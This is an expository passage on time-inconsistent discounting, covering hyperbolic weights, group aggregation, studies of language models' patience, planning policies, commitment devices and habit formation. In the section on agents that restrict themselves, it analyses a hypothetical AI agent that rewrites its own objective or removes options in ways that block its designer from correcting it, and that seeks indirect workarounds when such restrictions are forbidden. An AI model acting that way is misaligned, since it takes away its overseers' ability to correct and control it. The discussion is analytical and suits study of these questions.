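A planning program with γ = 0.9 that looks only fifty steps ahead is, strictly speaking, inconsistent, because its horizon slides. But each step adds only one new date, with a weight of at most 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Adding up the differences gives a maximum loss of about 0.1, on a scale where the highest possible total is about 10. For the agent that always postpones, the same formula gives 4, which is more than that agent could possibly lose, so it gives no useful limit.

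The designer has to put the lists of weights on a common scale before using the bound. If an exponential agent's weights are written as γ^(t−k), restarting from 1 at each date k, successive lists differ by a total of 1, and the bound on the loss is large even though the agent never reverses its plans. Writing the weights as γ^t instead removes the difference.

Small differences can still accumulate over a long life. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that puts a small weight δ on every future step and none on the current one, in an environment where waiting very slightly improves the rewards. The agent always prefers to start collecting rewards at the next step, and its loss comes close to the limit the formula allows.

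### Whether an AI agent ought to be consistent

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, complain that theorists of artificial general intelligence take over the economists' discounting formula and with it, unnoticed, the assumption that a rational agent is time-consistent. An explicit argument for that assumption would go something like this:

1. An agent that reverses its plans does worse than one that keeps them.
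2. A capable agent, or its designer, will foresee this and change the agent's discount function to prevent it.
3. Only exponential discounting prevents it.
4. So a capable agent will discount exponentially.

Whether reversing a plan is worse depends on which weights are used to judge it. The agent that always postpones clearly does worse. If it had stopped at step 1, it would have got 2/3 instead of nothing, which is better by its weights at step 0 and at step 1, and it would have lost nothing by its weights at any later step. The woman who takes $100 on day 30 does worse by her weights of day 0, but she gets what she prefers by her weights of day 30. Her choice is a mistake only if the earlier weights take priority, and the argument gives no reason why they should.

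Suppose the agent does foresee its reversals and can rewrite its own discount function. By its current weights, the best replacement is those same weights, attached to calendar dates. A hyperbolic discounter would therefore turn itself into the agent whose hyperbola starts on a fixed day, and it would have no reason to adopt an exponential curve. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that time-consistent discounting does not follow from rationality alone. The assumptions that economists normally make about rational choice require an agent's ranking at a given moment to be complete and free of cycles, and they place no restriction on how Monday's ranking relates to Tuesday's. Miller and Yampolskiy expect that a rational AGI would probably have inconsistent preferences and know that its future self will disagree with it, and they discuss what could complicate its efforts to fix the problem. (How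 such an agent should plan is the subject of the next section.)

If the discount weights must depend only on how far away a reward is from the present, then only exponential discounting lets an agent keep its plans. A designer may well want such weights, so that the agent treats the same offer the same way whenever it arrives, and so that copies started on different days agree. This is a reasonable engineering preference, but it is a weaker basis for exponential discounting than rationality would be, because a designer with a different preference could drop it.

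Consistency can also be a drawback when the objective represents what a person wants. A consistent agent keeps carrying out the plan that was best on its first day, even if the person has changed since then. The same problem arises when an agent works for two people, even if neither of them changes their mind.

### Serving people who discount differently

A household robot might work for a married couple, one of whom discounts at γ = 0.9 per period and the other at γ = 0.5. To give them equal say, the robot's designer averages the weights they place on each period.

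| Periods ahead | Patient partner | Impatient partner | Average | Share of the average that survives one more period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

The average of the two partners' exponential discount functions is not exponential. The last column rises towards 0.9 because the impatient partner contributes almost nothing to the weight on distant periods. Suppose the robot must choose between 10 units of benefit for the household and 13 units one period later. The patient partner would always wait, since 13 × 0.9 = 11.7, and the impatient one never would, since 13 × 0.5 = 6.5. When the 10 units are two periods away, the robot scores the options at 5.3 and 5.55 and plans to wait. When the 10 units are available immediately, it scores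 the options at 10 and 9.1 and takes the 10, reversing its plan even though neither partner has changed their mind.

Other ways of combining the couple's preferences have the same problem. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that when members of a group discount at different rates, every method of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous agreement and doesn't let one member decide for the group.

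Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning agents, and applies it to a single person with several goals as well. Suppose playing today is worth 0.5 to someone and working today is worth 0.3. The value of play fades fast with delay (γ = 0.5) and the value of work fades slowly (γ = 0.9). Adding up the discounted values gives:

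- play every day: 1.00
- work every day: 3.00
- play today, then work every day: 3.20
- play today and tomorrow, then work every day: 3.18

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. The next morning the same calculation gives the same answer, so an agent that follows it plays every day and ends up with the worst of the four.

Pitis proves that a combination of goals with different discount factors cannot keep its plans if the weights are fixed. He assumes that each goal and the combination satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and keep their plans, and that the combination is indifferent between two courses of action whenever every goal is. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, $V=\sum_i w_iV_i$ (plus a constant). For the combination to keep its plans, its value today must equal today's reward plus a discount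 factor γ times its value tomorrow. Discounting each goal by its own factor $\gamma_i$ gives goal i's value tomorrow the weight $w_i\gamma_i$, while discounting the combined value gives it the weight $w_i\gamma$. These weights match for every goal only if all the discount factors are equal.

His remedy is to let the weights depend on what has happened so far. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. On the second morning the weights are therefore 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more before getting to work now scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from now on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works. The agent has to store only one extra number for each goal. But a Markov decision process requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, and the combined reward now also depends on the changing weights,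 so playing earns less on the second day than on the first just because a day has passed.

Sozou's calculation about unreliable promises uses the same arithmetic. Each day that a promise survives shifts the person's belief away from the high risks, and Pitis's scheme shifts weight away from the impatient goals in exactly the same proportions. Shifting beliefs this way is just learning from evidence, but shifting weight between people is harder to justify. After ten periods, the consistent household robot gives the patient partner 1.8^10, or about 357, times the weight it gives the impatient one. On the first day the impatient partner would hardly have minded, because day ten seemed remote. But when day ten comes, she cares about it as much as he does, and the robot almost ignores her.

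Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period and considers it a strong reason not to rely on consistency over long horizons. He proposes a compromise in which the agent blends its carried-forward weights with a fresh set at each step, giving the carried weights a share η. The agent is fully consistent when η = 1 and starts afresh every day when η = 0. He tests this on someone who at first likes to play daily but gradually comes to prefer playing every tenth day. With η = 0, the agent plays for five days before settling into the new pattern, and the plan is worth 2.635 by the first day's weights. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for fourteen days and then settles into the new pattern, and the plan is worth 3.105. The highest possible value by the first day's weights is 3.200, so the compromise sacrifices little of that value while keeping the first day's preferences from controlling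 everything that follows.

If everyone discounted at the same rate, there would be no conflict. Pitis suggests that there may be an objective rate that a designer could impose on all the people an agent serves, but does not settle the question. A couple might reasonably object to an imposed rate too.

### The discount factor as a setting

Reinforcement learning systems have traditionally used one constant γ, largely for convenience. It keeps the discounted total finite, and it makes the value of a state equal to the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state, so an agent can learn from one step at a time. Lattimore and Hutter also mention an interpretation in which the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

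Engineers often describe γ by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the sum of all the weights. The horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. This is a rough guide, since a bit more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon. The horizon's length in time depends on the length of a step, so a robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of ten seconds.

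A small change in γ can reverse an agent's choices. Lamont and colleagues simulated an agent that could take a reward of 4 at any step, or forgo it for six steps in a row to collect 1,000. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the small reward and earned 792 over 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always waited for the large one and earned 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, probably because the planning algorithm only estimates each option's value and the two estimates were close. It didn't contradict its own plans at any setting, as the theorem predicts for an exponential discounter.

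The γ used in training therefore does not necessarily reflect how the designer values the future. Some researchers use discounting to make optimisation easier or to reduce overfitting. An engineer can train an agent with γ = 0.99 and then judge it by its undiscounted score. The agent still learns to act on the shorter horizon set by γ, which also affects how much it gains from changing its users, as a later section discusses.

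Exponential learning methods can also produce other curves. In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues used the identity

$$\frac{1}{1+kt}=\frac{1}{k}\int_0^1 \gamma^{\,1/k+t-1}\,d\gamma$$

which expresses a hyperbola as a weighted average of exponential curves. Their agent learned values for many discount factors at once, each by the usual step-by-step method, and combined them into an approximately hyperbolic value. They found that learning over several horizons together often improved the agent's play in Atari video games, whether or not it then acted on the hyperbolic combination. This is a benefit for learning, and gives no reason to prefer the hyperbola as an objective.

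### Offering money to language models

The γ in a training program applies to steps of training, so it doesn't determine how a chatbot will weigh $1,000 today against a larger sum next year. Researchers measure that by asking the chatbot, much as they ask people.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between $1,000 now and between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They calculated a discount weight for each delay from the delayed amount at which a model was equally likely to choose either option. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. The main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

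Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future, but the shape of a discount curve can't show this, because the weight also depends on the discount rate. With k = 1 per month, a hyperbolic discounter values $1,000 in five years at about $16, while an exponential discounter at 2% a month values it at about $298. All the delays in their test also start from the present, as in Thaler's, so a hyperbolic fit could come from subadditive discounting or from trouble with compound growth.

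Time consistency is easier to test in a language model than in a person if the model keeps no memory between conversations and the question mentions no date. Such a model will respond the same way next month as today, apart from random variation, so its choices are time-invariant by construction. By Halevy's result, any failure of stationarity is then also a failure of time consistency. A tester can find such a failure in one session by offering a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, then checking whether the choice changes when both are delayed by the same amount. This reasoning doesn't hold for an agent that keeps notes of its plans and reads them before it acts.

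Researchers disagree about how patient the models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolas to choices about sums of up to $1,000 and delays from a month to fifty years, and found that every model tested discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave newer models a standard 27-question form and found that they discounted less steeply than people. The models' discount rate k was below 0.005 per day, between a third and an eighth of the human figure of about 0.013. At the human rate, $100 in thirty days is worth $72 now, compared with $92 at k = 0.003. Newer models may be more patient, or the results may differ because the two studies asked different questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made one small model more present-biased and a slightly larger one in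 the same family more patient.

It may be premature to assign a discount rate to many models. Any discounter should be more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the payment and the delay across a grid of choices, and most models, including several built to reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a simpler check on 30 models. They asked each model to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some versions they said the result would be judged after one to five years. With that deadline, only the smaller sum can arrive in time, so the right choice doesn't depend on how patient the model is. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial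 models got 95% or more of these questions right, and the smaller Claude models among them relied on a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

A few words in the prompt can also change how patient a model appears. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that two reasoning models chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the kind of person they were deciding for. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, told models from 2023 and 2024 to answer as a rational investor, which made their answers about preferences and beliefs modestly more rational. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead added a fixed vector to Qwen3-4B's internal activations, which at the most effective setting multiplied the odds of a long-term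 answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. A designer can apparently adjust a model's patience after training, although stronger settings made the model's writing worse.

A model may also take the early payment because it didn't plan far enough ahead to work out what would follow from waiting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates discounting and limited planning separately, and allows for a model that plans one step ahead on some decisions and further on others. If limited planning is the cause, giving future rewards more weight won't help unless the model also plans further ahead.

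## How an agent plans when it expects to change its mind

An agent whose hyperbolic discount curve restarts at every date may later rank its options differently than it does now. Its behavior then depends on its reward function, its discount function, whether it foresees the conflict, and which ranking it acts on when the conflict comes.

### One gym membership, three policies

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a small example. An agent can go home or buy a gym membership, which costs 1. If it buys, it can exercise at the next step, which costs 16, or go home after all. Exercise brings a benefit of 30 one step later, and going home is worth 0. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1+t), so at the start the agent values its options as follows:

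- go home: 0
- buy, then go home: −1
- buy, exercise and enjoy the benefit: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

The best plan is to buy the membership and exercise. Once the agent has bought it, the fee is in the past and both remaining amounts are one step closer. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is still worth 0.

A naive agent works out the best plan again at each step and assumes it will carry the plan out, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home after buying, so it never buys. A resolute agent keeps using the weights it had at the start, so it buys and exercises.

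Under the starting weights, the resolute agent's outcome is worth 1, the sophisticated agent's 0 and the naive agent's −1. But under the weights that apply at the gym door, the resolute agent picks the worse option. Skalse and Abate prove that the three policies coincide under exponential discounting, so a designer who uses a constant discount factor γ doesn't have to choose between them.

In a computer program, naive and sophisticated planning can differ by a single number, the delay used to discount a simulated future choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes agents that score each action by simulating their own later choices. When the naive agent simulates a choice three steps ahead, it discounts as though it were still at the present step. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, because it will discount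 from that later step when it gets there. In one example, the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. The naive agent takes that route, intending to reach the café, but stops and eats doughnuts. The sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If there is no such route, it heads for the nearest doughnut shop from the start, unless the café is good enough that it would keep walking when it reached the shop.

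### A game between successive selves

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and keeps revising her plan. If she doesn't recognise that she does this, she typically becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift. If she does, she can bind herself in advance, or she can treat her future departures from the plan as a constraint, like her budget, and choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz called this second approach consistent planning, and it is what a sophisticated agent does.

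Economists model this planning problem as a game with one player, or "self", for each date. Each self controls only that date's action and ranks outcomes by that date's weights. Economists solve the game backward, first finding what the last self will do, then what the self before it will do given that choice, and so on back to the present.

Sophisticated planning can give more than one answer. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent's second self can take a reward of 1 immediately or 2 one step later. With d(1) = 1/2, it values both at 1, so it has no preference. Either choice is therefore consistent with sophisticated planning, even though the first self, one step earlier, values the rewards at 1/2 and 2/3 and so prefers the larger one.

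Ties are not the only cause. Lattimore and Hutter return to their agent that always postpones, whose reward for stopping is 1/2 at step 0, 2/3 at step 1 and 3/4 at step 2. That agent is naive. A sophisticated one with the same two-step horizon can follow either of two policies:

- Stop at every even step. At step 0 the agent takes 1/2, because if it waited, its next self would wait too, and any reward would fall outside its two-step window.
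- Stop at every odd step. At step 0 the agent waits, because it expects its next self to stop and collect 2/3.

Both are better than earning nothing. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the self that moves first would choose to wait for the 2/3. But the self at step 1 could also claim the right to choose. It would rather switch to the even-step policy and have its successor collect 3/4, and if every self reasons this way, the agent again postpones forever. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one sophisticated policy always exists in their setting, but they say that how the selves would settle on one is surprisingly understudied. They count this as another reason to give an agent consistent discounting.

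Sometimes a sophisticated agent has to randomise. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 now, with a 99% chance of facing the same choice two steps later, or start a 29-step wait for a reward of 100. With the same hyperbolic weights as in the gym example, starting the wait is worth about 3.3. If the agent expects to take the 1 every time, taking it now is worth only about 3.0, so it should start the wait. But if it expects to start the wait next time, taking the 1 first is worth about 4.1, so it should put the wait off. An agent that keeps no count of its visits therefore cannot settle on either action, and can predict its own behaviour correctly only if it randomises between them.

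### Four Saturdays

Foresight saves the sophisticated agent a wasted membership fee, but it can also make an agent worse off. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows both effects with one cinema programme. Over the next four Saturdays, the cinema will show a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and a Johnny Depp film, which a woman values at 3, 5, 8 and 13. She has quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so she gives everything after today half weight, however long the delay.

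In one version she must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so only the missed film matters. If she is naive, on the first Saturday she compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which now feels like a loss of 2.5, so she goes to the cinema. A week later she compares 5 with 4, and the week after that 8 with 6.5. She puts the report off each time and has to write it on the last Saturday, when she misses the Depp film.

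If she is sophisticated, she reasons backwards. On the third Saturday she would put the report off, because missing that day's film would feel like a loss of 8, while missing the Depp film a week later would feel like a loss of 6.5. So on the second Saturday she knows that waiting would mean missing the Depp film. That would still feel like a loss of 6.5, so she would rather write the report that day and miss the good film, a loss of 5. On the first Saturday she can therefore see the mediocre film, knowing that she will write the report a week later.

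In the other version, she has a coupon for one film and cannot afford a second. The naive woman skips the first two films because she expects to wait for the Depp film, but on the third Saturday she uses the coupon on the great film, worth 8, because the Depp film, worth 13 a week later, is worth only 6.5 to her then. The sophisticated woman foresees that she would do the same on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, she would therefore choose the good film, worth 5, over waiting for the great one, worth 4 to her then. She knows this on the first Saturday, when the good film a week later is worth only 2.5 to her, so she uses the coupon on the mediocre one.

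| | Writes the report in week | Value of the film she misses | Uses the coupon in week | Value of the film she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Naive | 4 | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

A sophisticated person is less inclined to wait than a naive one because she expects less of her later selves and predicts their behavior more accurately. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that she never acts later than a naive person with the same preferences. Her foresight helps when the cost is immediate, since present bias makes people act too late. But it can make matters worse when the reward is immediate, because people with present bias already act too early.

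Even a slight present bias can do a lot of damage, as an example with β = 0.9 and 26 weeks to act shows. If a chore takes 10% more effort each week, the naive person always prefers to wait until next week, because the effort then feels like only 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of today's. She ends up doing it in week 26, with nearly eleven times the original effort. The sophisticated person will accept one week's delay but not two, since 0.9 × 1.21 is more than 1, and she does the chore in week 2. If a prize grows by 10% a week instead, the naive person waits until week 25 and loses only about a tenth of the best prize. The sophisticated person sees that every later self would take the prize rather than wait another week, so she takes it in week 1.

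O'Donoghue and Rabin measure these losses by weighting all dates equally, as a person might from a distance, and they admit that comparing welfare is difficult when someone's rankings conflict. The result in the coupon example doesn't depend on equal weighting. Even with her present bias on the first Saturday, the sophisticated woman values the great film at 4 and the mediocre one at 3. She would rather have the naive woman's result, but she cannot rely on herself to wait for it.

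Foresight can also make someone act earlier than a person with no present bias would. In another of their examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Saturday is best on balance, but she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday, even though the paper will be worse. An observer who saw only the early start might conclude that she was unusually patient.

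### Paying to be bound

On the first Saturday, the woman with the coupon would put a value of 6.5 on a ticket that admitted her only to the Depp film, and she expects to get 3 without it. She would therefore give up anything less than 3.5 for the ticket, even though its only advantage is that it removes her other options. Someone with consistent preferences would pay nothing for it because she would wait anyway, and the naive woman would pay nothing because she believes she will wait.

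The sophisticated agent at the gym would give up any amount less than 1 at the start for a guarantee that it will exercise. Strotz distinguishes between binding oneself irrevocably and arranging a penalty for misbehaving. At the gym, any penalty above 1 for going home is enough to make the agent exercise, so it never incurs the penalty.

The difference matters when circumstances can change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent will be ill on the day, in which case exercising costs 36 instead of 16. If it binds itself irrevocably, it exercises even when ill, and the plan is worth

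$$-1+0.9\,(-8+10)+0.1\,(-18+10)=0$$

which is no better than staying at home. With a penalty of 2 for going home, it exercises when well and pays up when ill, and the plan is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. A good penalty is large enough to outweigh the temptation but small enough to give way to a serious reason.

A sophisticated agent doesn't always want a commitment device. When the woman has a report to write, her favorite date in week 1 is week 2, and she already expects to write it then. She would turn down a commitment device, and a researcher would be wrong to take this as evidence of naivety.

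### How much people foresee

O'Donoghue and Rabin cite alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that hold people's money until December) as evidence that some people expect their preferences to reverse. But they point out that people repeatedly fail to resist food or cigarettes while predicting that they will resist tomorrow. They think most people show some foresight and some overconfidence. Even restricting one's own later choices doesn't prove foresight, because three of Ainslie's pigeons did so after many trials and could have learned it from reward alone.

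The best-known evidence of naivety comes from gyms. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied attendance records from American health clubs. Many members who paid a flat monthly fee went so rarely that they would have saved money by buying ten-visit passes. A sophisticated member might choose the flat fee as a commitment to exercise, because it makes each visit free. But members also overestimated how often they would go, and those who quit tended to keep paying for a while after their last visit. Those late payments don't help as a commitment, but a naive person would make them if she always planned to cancel next week.

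Savings accounts provide the best-known evidence of sophistication. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin describe an experiment they ran with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had picked. The account paid no extra interest, so its main attraction was the restriction. A substantial minority opened one, and after a year the clients who had received the offer had saved more on average than those who had not. Women were more likely to accept if their answers to questions about delayed sums suggested present bias. Some clients may have wanted to keep the money from relatives rather than from themselves, and those who declined may have been naive, had consistent preferences or needed access to their savings.

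Later studies compare people's predictions with what they later do. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), asked people how much transcription work they would later agree to do for a given wage. Participants showed present bias when the day came but had predicted almost none. By contrast, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022) that payday-loan customers came close, on average, to predicting how likely they were to borrow again, and were willing to pay for an incentive not to. A likely reason for the difference is that regular borrowers have seen their plans fail many times and newcomers to transcription have not.

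Economists call the cases between full naivety and full sophistication partial naivety. The person believes her future selves will have a present bias of β̂, which lies between her true β and 1. The report-writing example shows that even a modest underestimate of the bias can do harm, although she knows she has it. The woman's true β is 0.5. If she believes it will be above 5/8, or 0.625, she expects to write the report on the third Saturday rather than miss the Depp film. She therefore puts it off on the second and finishes in week 4, as if she were fully naive. If β̂ is below 8/13, or about 0.615, she writes it in week 2, like a fully sophisticated person. Between the two values, she expects to put the report off in week 2 and write it in week 3, so she writes it in week 1 instead.

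Researchers may be able to infer someone's type from when that person completes a task, without offering a commitment device. Freeman developed a framework for doing this in a more general version of O'Donoghue and Rabin's setting.

### Keeping a resolution without a lock

A resolute agent keeps to a plan because she adopted it, so she gets the benefit of a commitment device without needing one. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this way of choosing in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that a resolute agent will do better than someone who has to spend resources on commitment devices, or who chooses only among plans her later selves will follow.

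The coupon example suits his argument well. If the woman resolves to wait for the Depp film and does so, all her selves do better than under the sophisticated policy. On the first Saturday she values the result at 6.5 instead of 3, and on later Saturdays she still has a film to see, whereas under the sophisticated policy she has already used her coupon.

But by the third Saturday the mediocre film is no longer an option, and she is choosing between a great film now, worth 8, and the Depp film next week, worth 6.5. Strotz thought it irrational to keep to a plan only because it was once the best one, and on this view her earlier resolution gives her no reason to wait. A defender of resolute choice can reply that if she reasoned this way, and knew it, she would have used the coupon in week 1 and would not have this choice now. That is a good argument for becoming someone who keeps resolutions,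 but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to keep this one, since she still has the coupon and can't change how she got here.

The gym is a harder case for McClennen, because the self at the gym door ranks exercising, at −1, below never having joined, so there is no shared gain to appeal to. Going home today may also make her trust her resolutions less in future, and if she values that trust at more than 1, she will exercise even by her present weights. But a sophisticated agent with the same values would exercise too, so she doesn't need to be resolute.

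### Agents that can restrict themselves

The designer of an artificial agent can choose which weights it uses, which avoids the question of why a later self should comply. An agent that keeps its starting weights behaves just like the agent in the previous section whose hyperbola begins on a fixed day.

A resolute agent has to know how long it has been running, so it needs a clock or a record of its history. Naive and sophisticated agents can choose by the current state alone. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can take 2 now or 3 at the next step. If a resolute agent starts there, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it arrives after two steps, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. If an operator restarts the agent and wipes its memory, it will calculate from the new starting time and may drop a plan it was halfway through. A program that replans at every step and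 restarts its discount curve each time is naive, even if its designers didn't intend that.

A sophisticated artificial agent has the same motive to bind itself as a person does, and may have better ways to do it. It might delete an option, give another program control of its budget, or rewrite its own objective. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent may gain by giving up some reward to commit itself if it knows it is about to become short-sighted for a while. In one of their examples, the agent can take a sure reward that it values at 8, or continue towards a course that it values at 9. It foresees that its next self would abandon that course and leave it with 5, so it takes the 8. It would give up any amount less than 1 to commit its next self to the better course.

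An agent that spends resources on removing its own options may therefore be planning correctly for its discount function. The designer may still object, because a restriction that binds the agent when its preferences change may also stop it from responding to new information, as with the gym-goer who is ill, or stop the designer from correcting its objective. The designer could forbid such restrictions, but a sophisticated agent would then look for indirect ones, such as the longer route around the doughnut shop. Giving the agent consistent discount weights removes its motive to restrict itself. This isn't possible when the agent is planning for a person whose own weights are inconsistent, and whether it should then hold her to her earlier plan is a separate question.

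## When tastes themselves change

The agent with the gym membership valued exercise the same way throughout, and only the delay before the effort and the benefit changed. A person may also come to value exercise differently, because she has got used to it or is tired that day. In that case her reward function has changed, and a model must include a rule for how it changes.

A discount function multiplies all the rewards due on one date by the same number, so it cannot reverse the order of two rewards that arrive in full on that date. Suppose that on the 5th a woman prefers tea to coffee for noon on the 12th, but at noon on the 12th she prefers coffee. Discounting can't explain the switch, so if she has learned nothing relevant and isn't making a mistake, her taste has changed.

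The choice between fries and salad is harder to classify, because most of the salad's benefit comes a period later. A late switch to fries could come from extra weight on the present or from a new liking for fries. Some writers don't separate these causes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, describe time preference as a taste for consumption in 1984 that keeps growing as 1984 approaches, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, list present bias among the ways preferences change. Her ranking of dated meals changes in both cases. But if she is only present-biased, her enjoyment of each meal stays the same, and an assistant that knows her discount function can predict her switches from the calendar. To predict a change of taste, it would have to know what causes the change.

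It is hard to tell whether advertising changes people's tastes or only what they believe about a product. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith held that advertisers create new wants. Stigler and Becker reply that people want jewellery for the prestige, and that an advertisement changes only their belief, true or false, about how much prestige a necklace will bring. One test is to correct a false belief. If the buyer learns that nobody was impressed and no longer wants the necklace, the advertisement had changed her beliefs. If she still wants it, the advertisement had probably changed her taste. The test can fail for prestige, though, because a necklace becomes prestigious once advertising convinces enough people that it is.

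### Habit and addiction

The standard economic model of habit comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. A person's utility at time t depends on her consumption of an ordinary good y, her consumption of a habit-forming good c, and a stock S that sums up her past consumption of c:

$$u(t)=u[y(t),c(t),S(t)],\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=c(t)-\delta S(t)-h[D(t)]$$

Each cigarette adds to the stock, and the effects of past smoking fade at the rate δ (not a discount factor here). D is the money she spends to speed up or slow this fading. For a harmful good, a larger stock lowers her utility, so the same cigarette leaves her with less utility than it once did. A larger stock can also make her want the next cigarette more.

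She takes all this into account when she plans. Smoking today makes smoking tomorrow more attractive, but it also adds to a harm that may grow with the stock. Near a steady level of consumption, Becker and Murphy find that more smoking now leads to more smoking later if

$$(\sigma+2\delta)\,a_{cS}>-a_{SS}$$

Here σ is her rate of time preference, a_cS measures how much the stock increases her desire for another cigarette, and −a_SS measures how quickly the harm from adding to the stock grows. Impatient people meet the condition more easily, because they give less weight to future harm. Even a patient person can meet it if the stock increases her desire enough.

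A short run shows what can follow. Suppose half the stock fades each month, so that next month's stock is 0.5S + c, and suppose a smoker's best plan is to smoke c = 0.6S − 1 cigarettes a day, or none if that is negative. At a stock of 10 she smokes 5 a day and the stock stays at 10. Two women follow this rule, one starting just above that level and the other just below it:

| Month | Cigarettes a day, starting stock 11 | Cigarettes a day, starting stock 9 |
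|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 15.5 | 0 |

The gap from 10 grows by a tenth each month, so one woman becomes a heavy smoker and the other quits, even though they have the same utility function and follow the same rule. The straight-line rule is an approximation that works best near the tipping point. Becker and Murphy use such tipping points to explain why few people smoke lightly for long, and why a temporary strain such as a divorce can start a lasting addiction.

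They call the smoker's preferences stable because the function u never changes, although her ranking of a cigarette against a cup of coffee changes as her stock grows. Yuengert objects that the model gives her no reason to restrict her own choices, since she expects to carry out her plan, and so cannot explain addicts who deliberately put the drug out of their reach. Gruber and Köszegi (2001) extended the model to smokers with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives the sophisticated ones a reason to restrict their choices. Their model treats habit and present bias separately, and a smoker can have both.

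### Predicting a hungry self

Hunger changes tastes within hours, and people have had a lifetime of practice with it. They still predict its effects badly. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), propose that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will move but underestimate the distance. If someone in state s′ predicts how much she will enjoy consuming c in state s, her prediction is

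$$\tilde u(c,s\,|\,s')=(1-\alpha)\,u(c,s)+\alpha\,u(c,s')$$

Suppose fries are worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 4 when she is full, while salad is worth 6 either way. She is hungry now and is ordering for a time when she will be full. She predicts what fries will be worth to her then by averaging the two values, with weight α on her present value and 1 − α on her future one. With α = 0 she predicts correctly, and with α = 1 she assumes her present tastes will last. With α = 0.5 she expects fries to be worth 7 and orders them, then wishes she had salad when they arrive. With α = 0.2 she expects fries to be worth 5.2 and orders the salad.

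The Amsterdam snack experiment fits this pattern. Of the people who were full but would be hungry at delivery, 56% ordered an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who were hungry but would be full. Both figures lie between the 26% for people who were full both times and the 78% for people who were hungry both times. Loewenstein and colleagues take these last two figures as people's true tastes when full and when hungry. That assumption is generous, since many people in those two groups changed their choice on the day.

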